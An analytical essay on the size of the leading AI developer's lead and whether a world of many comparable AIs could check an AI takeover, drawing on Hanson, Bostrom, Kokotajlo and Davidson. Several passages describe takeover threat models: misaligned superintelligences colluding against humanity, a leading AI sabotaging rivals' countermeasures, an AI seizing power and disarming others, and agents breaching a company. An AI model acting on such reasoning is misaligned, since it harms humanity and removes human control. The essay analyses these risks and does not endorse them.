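# How far the leading AI developer is ahead, and what the gap says about a world of many AIs

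## What a lead is, and why its size matters for a world of many AIs

A few dozen companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents. At any date, one of them has the most capable model and the others trail it. The gap matters to customers mainly when they choose a product, but it also matters to people who worry about where advanced AI might lead. Some of them expect that no AI system, and no owner of one, will seize control of the world, because other systems of about the same strength will prevent it. In a *multipolar* world like this, several independent actors hold advanced AI of comparable power and none can overrule the rest, whereas in a unipolar world one actor can.

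At the end of 2026, the American field is smaller than China's. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which began as AI companies, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which did not. It treats Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) as the contenders for the lead. China has dozens of developers. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), but Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also maintain model families.

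### The optimistic argument

People have several reasons to prefer many powers to one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points to the historical association of unchecked rule with totalitarianism and genocide, and to the danger that nuclear-armed rivals would strike first if they saw one project about to win everything. Whether a multipolar world is likely is a separate matter, and the hopeful case for it runs roughly like this:

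1. Many developers, in more than one country, will hold AI systems of comparable power.
2. If one of these systems turns hostile, or its owner does, the others will be strong enough to stop it.
3. The others will choose to stop it, rather than join it or look away.
4. So no single system or owner takes control.

Premise 1 is the subject here.

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) sets out the argument more fully than most. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the darker of its two endings, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with bioweapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest ought to be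 able to fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and pathogen sensors. He estimated that these measures, combined with better immune defences, could cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. He also argued that software firms with a very good bug-finder would find security flaws before releasing their code, and that people would have their own, slightly weaker AIs to check what they read for manipulation by a superhuman persuader.

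Buterin argued that a high chance of an attack at least partly failing might be enough to deter it, even if the defenders would not win cleanly. But he acknowledged that "defense is unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead".

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and some of the replies had little to do with the size of the lead. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences (systems far more capable than people, with goals their makers did not intend) would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Abram Demski doubted that even hundreds of top companies would help much, since they would all train on similar data with similar methods. These are serious objections to the idea that other AIs would protect humanity, and they apply even if the lead is small. A large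 lead would defeat that idea even without these objections.

There are few real cases of one AI system checking another. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. GLM-5.2 was some way behind the best American models, so the episode fits Buterin's hope that a defender can be a little weaker and still succeed. But this single episode is little evidence of how a defender would fare against an attacker that has planned for the defence.

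The size of the lead matters because a defender can be only so much weaker than the attacker. In the LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo said six months was probably too much, because the stronger AI might find a strategy that the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the best model even during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. At least one of those companies would still need an AI it could trust, and he expected the extra work of building one to take more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast such an explosion might go, replied that six months seemed fine, since a takeover and the physical infrastructure around it would take years to roll out.

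The two differ less about the lag than about what to compare it with. *The Polarity Problem* says to expect a unipolar result if the first power-seeking system gains power quickly relative to the wait for the second, though it rightly adds that this is too vague to assign probabilities with. If a takeover requires three years of factory building, a rival six months behind has two and a half years to respond with systems as good as those the leader started from. If a takeover requires three months, it is over before the rival has such systems. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Utopia in the Fog* grants that a self-improving AI might get one but doubts that this is the most likely outcome.

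### Time lag and level gap

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models and is the only one outsiders can test, while the true frontier also counts unreleased models. The *leader* is the developer at the frontier, and a *follower* is any developer behind it. A *near-peer* is a follower close enough to take the lead with a single release. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to others, by any route, including published research, employees who change jobs, and *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another).

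In late November 2026, which AI developer leads depends on the measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results. ITHome's weekly round-up of the rankings, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), shows Gemini 4 Carbon first in the week to 22 November on Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and no OpenAI model in the overall top ten. On a third index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic tie at about 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Since the order of the three companies changes with the test, they are near-peers, at least in what they have released.

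Analysts measure a lead in two ways. A *time lag* is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. A *level gap* is the difference in their measured capability on the same date, in points on an index. Epoch AI reports both for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model.

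Whether one quotes a lead in months or in points makes no difference while progress is steady, but it matters a great deal once the pace changes. In a hypothetical example, the leader gains 1 point a month and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is 6 points. The leader's pace then triples.

| | Leader's pace | Time lag | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 point a month | 6 months | 6 points |
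| After it, if the lag stays constant | 3 points a month | 6 months | 18 points |
| After it, if the gap stays constant | 3 points a month | 2 months | 6 points |

In the middle row, the follower repeats everything the leader did, exactly six months later. The gap widens by 2 points a month for six months and then settles at 18 points, which is a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Someone who tracked only the lag would see no change. To keep the gap at 6 points, the follower would have to speed up when the leader did, and its lag would then shrink to two months. So a record of followers staying about six months behind for years would not be reassuring about a period in which AI accelerates AI research, unless we also knew whether the lag or the gap tends to stay constant, and why.

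A milder version of this occurred in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed models had gained nine points in those few months, reaching 60, so the gap in points was large even though the lag in time was short.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower takes the same path as the leader at the same speed. scaling01 estimated the backward-looking gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about five months. The forward-looking estimate,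 which had wide error bars, was that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about eight and a half to nine months after that model's release. "Time lag" normally means the backward-looking gap, which needs no forecast, but the forward-looking gap is what matters to someone who hopes that a second AI will arrive in time to restrain the first.

### Firms, countries and the public

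"Multipolar" can mean that several firms are close to the frontier, that several countries are, or that anyone can download a frontier model. One of these can be true without the others. If three American firms were level with one another, China lagged by two years, and nobody published any weights, the world would be multipolar by company but unipolar by country.

At least three firms are currently close together, all of them American. This is reassuring only to the extent that they would stay independent under pressure. They all operate under one government, and Kokotajlo pointed out that in the less grim ending of *AI 2027* the American companies merge. Rivals that a merger or a government order can combine into one project are a weaker check than rivals in different countries.

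The gap between countries has been larger. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. But a country's position may be more secure than that of any company in it. Gul argues that China would stay in the race even if one or two of its developers failed badly, because it has so many others.

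Whether a model is open to the public is a separate question from whether it is Chinese, although most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max as closed, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, rightly separates the two questions, because the prospects of Chinese developers depend largely on how many advanced chips they can get, while those of open models also depend on which companies choose to publish. Meta's chief executive, for example, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was backing away from them. Even an open model may be too large for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and running a model of that size takes hardware that few individuals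 own.

The averages for the two groups are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models covers the years since 2023, while its average of four months for open-weight models covers only the period since January 2026.

These distances also vary with the ability being measured. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. That may be right, but those benchmarks did not measure the cyber capabilities Amodei was describing. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model,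 also Chinese, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which is within Amodei's range. The cyber figure is more useful than the general one for arguments about AIs defending people against other AIs.

### Three views of where the lead is going

People who agree that the future is multipolar may have quite different worlds in mind. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world with almost endlessly many AIs. These two worlds, together with one in which there is a single winner, roughly match the three positions that people take on premise 1.

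Some expect followers to stay close and power to stay spread out. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* supports this view by describing a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with new research, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes again. Others, including Kokotajlo, think a short lead can become decisive, since the leader may use it to keep rivals from ever catching up. A view between these two is that a small group of firms will share the lead while everyone else falls behind. Ho leans toward this view, treating computing power as the biggest factor in who can compete. Ho doubts that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference through cleverness and copying, but does not rule it out.

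People disagree partly about how far ahead the leaders are now. The published lags understate the leaders' advantage if leaders hold back their best models, or if two models with equal scores give their owners very unequal power. People also disagree about how fast ideas leak, and whether distillation will keep working once leaders try to stop it. The hardest question to settle is what happens when AI does much of the research. In April 2026 Ho judged the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more computing power could then use more and better AIs to develop the next models, and could pull away even if their rivals' share of the chips stayed the same. Followers would stay close through such a period only if the leader's discoveries also reached them faster.

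## The view that followers stay close and power stays spread out

The economist Robin Hanson defended this view in 2008 on a blog he then shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought that one AI, once it could redesign itself, might go from obscurity to ruling the world in weeks. In their exchange, which became a free e-book in 2013, they agree that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, but disagree about whether one project could keep the gains to itself. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

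Hanson doubted a scenario in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software (quoted from one of his books in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He was not writing about companies with the budgets of today's leaders, and his scenario is much easier to argue against than the claim that one of three giant firms might pull away from the other two. Still, most of his reasons apply to both cases.

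### Hanson's argument from many small innovations

Hanson never set the argument out as a list, but his posts supply each of these steps:

1. A capable AI depends on a very large number of improvements, most of them small.
2. Any one developer finds only a small share of them.
3. Most improvements reach other developers, because their owners sell or publish them, or because rivals copy them.
4. A developer that works alone would therefore have to out-invent everyone else combined, which none can do.

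Hanson based his claim that improvements are mostly small on research into innovation, which finds that most of its value comes from many modest steps. Innovations that help with everything are rare, and they usually need many smaller ones to support them. Since "intelligence" covers practically all mental tasks, he did not expect a single trick to improve them all at once. He compared a mind to New York. The city's design faults are easy to list, but few people would move to a better-designed city built from scratch elsewhere, because most of New York's value comes from what is already there.

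Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would make people better at intellectual work, including building tools. Engelbart understood much of what later made office software useful, but his team did not become radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools like these also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

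Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved too little of what his team depended on. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress rises by 0.5%. If it makes half of the progress it uses, the same boost raises its overall progress by 25%. Hanson's argument would therefore stop working for a leader that gets nearly all its advances from its own staff and its own AIs, because that leader would keep nearly all the benefit of making them more productive.

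Hanson expected sharing to beat working alone. He wrote that new technologies tend to start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards, as cars did. After that, "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups". A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few for the same reason. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned, since two AIs that each formed a concept of an apple would in effect store it in different languages. The field has since moved toward common standards, as Hanson expected. Tech Defused's *State of AI in 2026* reports, from a podcast discussion between the researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, that the designs of different companies' models are converging. But a developer still can't copy a skill directly from a rival's model into its own, and methods spread more easily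 than learned content, except through distillation.

He also argued from history that first movers have gained less with each great economic transition. By his account, when farming spread into new regions, the invading farmers made up 20–50% of the later population and the rest were locals who had learned to farm. Western Europe began the Industrial Revolution, yet its share of world population fell from about 18% in 1500 to about 4% today. Hanson thought that, even allowing for emigration, western Europeans had gained less than a factor of 2.5 in descendants. Counting descendants understates how uneven the gains were, as he partly conceded by noting that Europe gained more in wealth. He also allowed that the leading nation in a future transition might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. That would fall far short of one AI ruling everyone, but power would still be concentrated,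 as it was for the people Britain ruled.

Hanson found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He was discussing software copies of human brains, which he thought were a likelier route to machine intelligence than hand-written AI. A year was a small lead by the standards of that debate, but it is twice the six months that Kokotajlo now considers probably too much. Hanson also guessed that an economy of machine minds would double in somewhere between a week and a month. Even at one doubling a month, it would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in a year. This did not worry him because he expected the leader to sell its product and so share the growth with its customers and suppliers. His case against a runaway leader therefore depends more on trade than on the length of the lead.

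Hanson still held to his main point in a later interview, which AI Impacts summarises. He said that organisms and industries progress through lots of little things and that intelligence probably does too. He also said that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind. Another economist, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed that superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner" if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson took the possibility so seriously.

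Developments since 2008 fit poorly with one of Hanson's views. He admired Cyc, a project that tried to build an AI by entering common-sense facts by hand, and he called the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". Modern language models come close to that recipe. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objects that Hanson's view seems to imply that deep learning could not work at all. That goes a bit far, since Hanson also said in 2011 that most AI successes came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of what followed. But if progress depends so much on hardware, sharing ideas will not by itself keep followers close.

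### Who holds the view now

Current versions of this view tend to start from how quickly other developers have matched the leaders. In July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, NDTV quoted Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, as saying that "soon there won't be a gap at all" between open and closed models. This is the boldest of these claims and the least well supported. Padmanabhuni was extrapolating from a fall in the gap from ten months to four, but copying can't close it completely. A follower needs something to copy and then time to build it, so it would have to make its own discoveries to catch up.

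Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of Future Shift Labs, was more careful in the same article, saying that "breakthroughs are diffusing far more quickly" than a year earlier. He added that serving millions of users remained harder than building a capable model. Moonshot ran into this difficulty within two days of the launch, when it paused new subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity.

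Gul bases his version on the number and variety of Chinese developers rather than on any one model. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi released its first models in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan joined in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the Americans at everything, but that different companies may lead in different abilities, as ByteDance has in video. OpenRouter's figures show that newcomers can quickly build models people want, but not that these companies are near the frontier, because use depends heavily on price.

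Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can make much use of it. They also oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few developers, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They use "diffusion" mainly to mean adoption by users, not rivals catching up with a leader. But slow adoption would give a trailing rival more time to respond, which was Davidson's point about takeovers.

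A new company, Noeri, is pursuing another route to many AIs. According to a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have raised $110 million to pursue what they call "plural intelligence". They want thousands of models to define the frontier, with powerful models drawing on the private data of separate organisations. So far this is an aim with few technical details. It also reverses Hanson's mechanism, since keeping each organisation's data from spreading to the others would keep the models distinct.

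### How knowledge leaves a leading developer

The most obvious way for followers to learn a leader's methods is to read its research papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. A good paper gives rivals the method and evidence that it works, but it usually leaves out the failed attempts and the many small settings that make a large training run succeed.

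When researchers change companies, they take with them much of what papers leave out. Lambert and Raschka, in Tech Defused's account, describe ideas spreading quickly this way. Researchers can't lawfully take code or confidential files, but they remember which approaches failed, and that alone can save a rival months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. These moves probably do more to keep American companies close to one another than to help Chinese ones, since fewer people move between the two countries' leading developers.

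An open release gives rivals more than a paper does, and faster. They can use the model's abilities immediately, study its structure, and train it further. But the download may not include the training data or methods, so a company can run an open model without being able to build the next one.

The cheapest way for followers to catch up is to learn that something is possible. Before a method has worked anywhere, a research director has to divide money among many uncertain ideas. Once a rival has shown a result, the director can drop most of the alternatives and spend heavily on the one that worked. A leader can't easily prevent this while selling a product, because the product shows others what is possible.

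### How reasoning models spread after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Earlier chatbots mostly began answering immediately, but o1 first worked through a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI had trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained to favour the ones that earn a reward. The company showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about a question. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

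Other developers had reasoning models of their own within months:

| Release | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview (open-weight) |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 (open-weight) |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 |
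| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

DeepSeek first previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1 about four months after o1-preview and reported results comparable to o1's on reasoning tasks. It also published a paper explaining how it trained the model. The model tried each problem several times, a program checked the answers in subjects such as mathematics and code, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. An early version learned to reason at length without any worked examples to imitate. So by late January 2025, a method that OpenAI had tried to keep to itself was available to everyone in some form.

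This is good evidence that withholding the details of a method does not keep the idea secret for long. It is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Counting from o1's release also makes the followers look closer than they probably were. Reports of an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, widely taken to be the forerunner of o1, date from November 2023, so OpenAI had probably been working on the approach for at least ten months before the release.

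The spread of reasoning models is also an imperfect fit for Hanson's theory. Training a model to reason at length was a fairly big, compact idea, closer to the lumpy innovations he thought rare, and it spread quickly because it was compact. Rivals can grasp one large idea from a product launch much more easily than they can work out a thousand small improvements to data, software and hardware from outside. Hanson's small innovations make a sudden leap by one developer less likely, but if a single company gathers enough of them privately, they could also make its lead harder to copy.

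### Whether ideas keep leaking once they are worth hiding

Critics see this as the weakest step in the argument. Much of AI's record of openness comes from years when researchers wanted to publish and secrets had little value. As the stakes rise, a leader has more reason to publish nothing, restrict what staff know and keep its best system in-house. Hanson said that if an AI's takeoff lasted two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

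Hanson's main reply is that he expected a successful project to start selling its product, even at the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. OpenAI did this with o1. It kept the method secret but sold access, which showed every competitor where to look. Rivals also work on the same problems with similar tools, so some of them will find the same answers without any leak.

The reply is strong for discoveries that end up in products, but weaker for those a company uses internally, such as a better way to organise thousands of AI agents doing research. The company could use such a discovery to make faster progress, and customers would see only the resulting models. It would still need revenue to pay for its computers, but it could earn that by selling models less capable than its best.

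Leaks also depend on choices by developers and governments. Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a competition ends up, and he advised anyone worried about domination to encourage the ones that narrow the gap. These include information leaks, shared standards and firms owning large stakes in one another. Stricter security tends to widen the gap. A company that limits which employees can see its training methods, to protect those methods from spies and criminals, also limits what those employees can take to a competitor.

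## The view that a short lead can become decisive

People who think the leader could pull away for good usually appeal to the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage if it could take over the world, whether or not it chooses to. If it does take over, the result is what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a dictator, an AI or a democratic world government.

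### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

Bostrom compares the lag between the leading project and the next one with what he calls the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes it before anyone else starts, but if it is much longer, several projects will be partway through at once.

To find out how long lags usually are, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important:

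| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

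Bostrom concluded that a leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. A fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or weeks, would be shorter than that, so he thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through one at the same time. He thought it highly likely that several would do so in a slow takeoff, lasting many years or decades. In a takeoff of moderate speed, either outcome would be possible.

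Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and they all concern hardware. A country that knows how to build a bomb still has to make the plutonium, whereas a developer with enough computers can use a new training method as soon as it understands the method. Bostrom suggested that mathematics might be a closer comparison to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. That lead lasted for years, and outsiders could not respond to it because they did not know about it.

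Bostrom thought the leader could win even if its rivals were partway through the takeoff, because progress may speed up near the end. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the next project. The first nine months take its AI to the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. The last three months take it to superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover, so the gap in capability has become enormous even though the lag is still six months.

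He also doubted that copying would always help followers. A developer that is far enough behind may not understand the leader's discoveries, or may lack the systems needed to use them. And a project run by AIs would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, discussed the chapter in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. He agreed that a very fast change would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The group considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano noted that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He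 thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. Today's leading developers spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller multiple, but confiscation is just as much of a threat to them.

### Kokotajlo's argument for gradual progress

Many people drew the conclusion that gradual progress would keep any one project from dominating. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, had already questioned this when Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, attacked it with an argument from history. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In outline, he argued:

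1. Since the Industrial Revolution, technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's has probably been enough to conquer them, although for much of earlier history it was not.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years is worth as much as 30 years used to be.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and an AI developer could well have one.
4. The leader could keep its lead for the few years that matter by hoarding its results.

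Kokotajlo supported the last step with a simple model in which each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. A project that hoards its ideas can use them as well as everything that others publish, so it has more ideas than anyone else. It therefore makes faster progress and adds to its hoard faster. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, partly because human spies would still have to work their way up through an organisation.

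One commenter objected that if you moved the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, its army would collapse, because the trade and supply networks it relied on would not exist yet. Another pointed out that the proper comparison was a single company sent back 30 years, not a whole country, but thought Kokotajlo's claims still held. Kokotajlo later explained that he had imagined the company taking over the US government with the help of AI-assisted lobbying and activism, not fighting it.

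Christiano's main objection was that companies sell the use of their inventions because the revenue pays for more inventions, so a company that hoards its inventions will fall behind those that sell. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies often fund a project for years without a profit, as Google's parent did with DeepMind. But he came to accept that this would be harder in an economy growing very fast, because investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. A government could still fund it by taxing the growing economy. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and by the end they disagreed mainly about companies.

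The programmer Wei Dai suggested getting around the money problem by selling the service and keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell access to their best-known models in roughly this way. This brings in revenue but doesn't keep all the ideas secret, as rivals showed by matching OpenAI's o1 within months.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo described what he had come to see as his worst mistake, which none of the commenters had found. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the whole field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300, the leader is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same hoard puts the leader less than four months ahead, and staying three years ahead would require a hoard of 3,000.

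Whether the hoard grows that much depends on who makes the discoveries. Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If the leader makes only a small part of the field's discoveries, it will therefore lose most of its lead, measured in time, as the field speeds up, even if it never publishes anything. This conclusion is close to Hanson's position, though Kokotajlo reached it while trying to repair an argument for the opposite view.

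He said the original argument was wrong and recommended leaving the post out of a review of posts from 2019. But he still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research became concentrated. He guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He did not derive the 30%, but he was right to make the leader's share of the research the central issue, because that share could rise quickly if AIs do the research and the leader has the best AIs.

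### How people state the view now

*AI 2027* (2025) describes research becoming concentrated in this way. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its AIs to speed up its own research, so a gap of a few months becomes a huge difference in capability. Kokotajlo, Alexander and their co-authors conclude that the leading country will "by default accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage", and they expect the race to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". One of them later told a critic that the real race was closer than he had realised, but he still thought it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years.

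Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers how a country could gain a decisive lead peacefully. Once AIs and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, and the largest could end up making nearly everything the world produces. Davidson thought a single company less likely to manage this than a country, but still found the idea "strikingly plausible".

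The objection that worried Davidson most was that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The leader's AIs would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. German factories, for example, would learn from building robots to American designs. He tentatively concluded that the United States or China could outgrow the rest of the world only through a coordinated effort to stop the copying. He thought this would most likely happen if America and its allies extended their controls on chip exports.

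Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong thread on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that however fast the leader moves, human engineers elsewhere will need about as long as ever to take a product apart and work out how to make it. Davidson replied that AIs would speed up copying too, and that someone copying a product starts with clues the inventor didn't have. They had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of countries with no comparable AI, or with AI six months older than the leader's, while Davidson thought these countries might be able to rent the best AI. Davidson said that if two American companies were neck and neck, competition between them could give German firms access to AI good enough to copy American technology. A close race between companies could therefore protect even countries that have no leading developer of their own.

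They also disagreed about how much a leader could build in six months. Kokotajlo said that if everything moved 100 times faster, six months would bring about 50 years of progress in military technology, enough for a country like Israel to defeat the United States. Davidson agreed that the lead in AI would be very large but was less sure that factories and robots could multiply fast enough to exploit it. He also said the leader would need other companies, such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML could turn down a bad offer and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or bribe its staff. Even so, he put the chance of his fastest scenario, in which superintelligences design and build tiny robots within three months, at more than 5% but less than 50%.

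### Turning a lead into control

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured using this monopoly to threaten or launch a first strike. The US government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. So a lead of 49 months did not give the United States lasting control.

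It is unclear whether America was unable or unwilling to dominate the world. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought America could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but chose not to. Another commenter, in Grace's reading group, doubted that a few bombs would have been enough, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Both may be right, since the early American arsenal was small and killing millions of people in peacetime would have been politically unacceptable.

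Bostrom gives the most attention to whether the leader would be willing to seize power. He argues that people hesitate because they dislike staking everything on a gamble, because conspirators fear being eliminated next, and because wars of conquest are so destructive. An AI might be willing to gamble and would have no co-conspirators, and with a large enough lead it might disarm everyone else without bloodshed. This argument is convincing for an AI that wants power but less so for a company or government run by people, although *AI 2027* adds that a small group with completely loyal AIs would no longer need the cooperation of anyone who might object.

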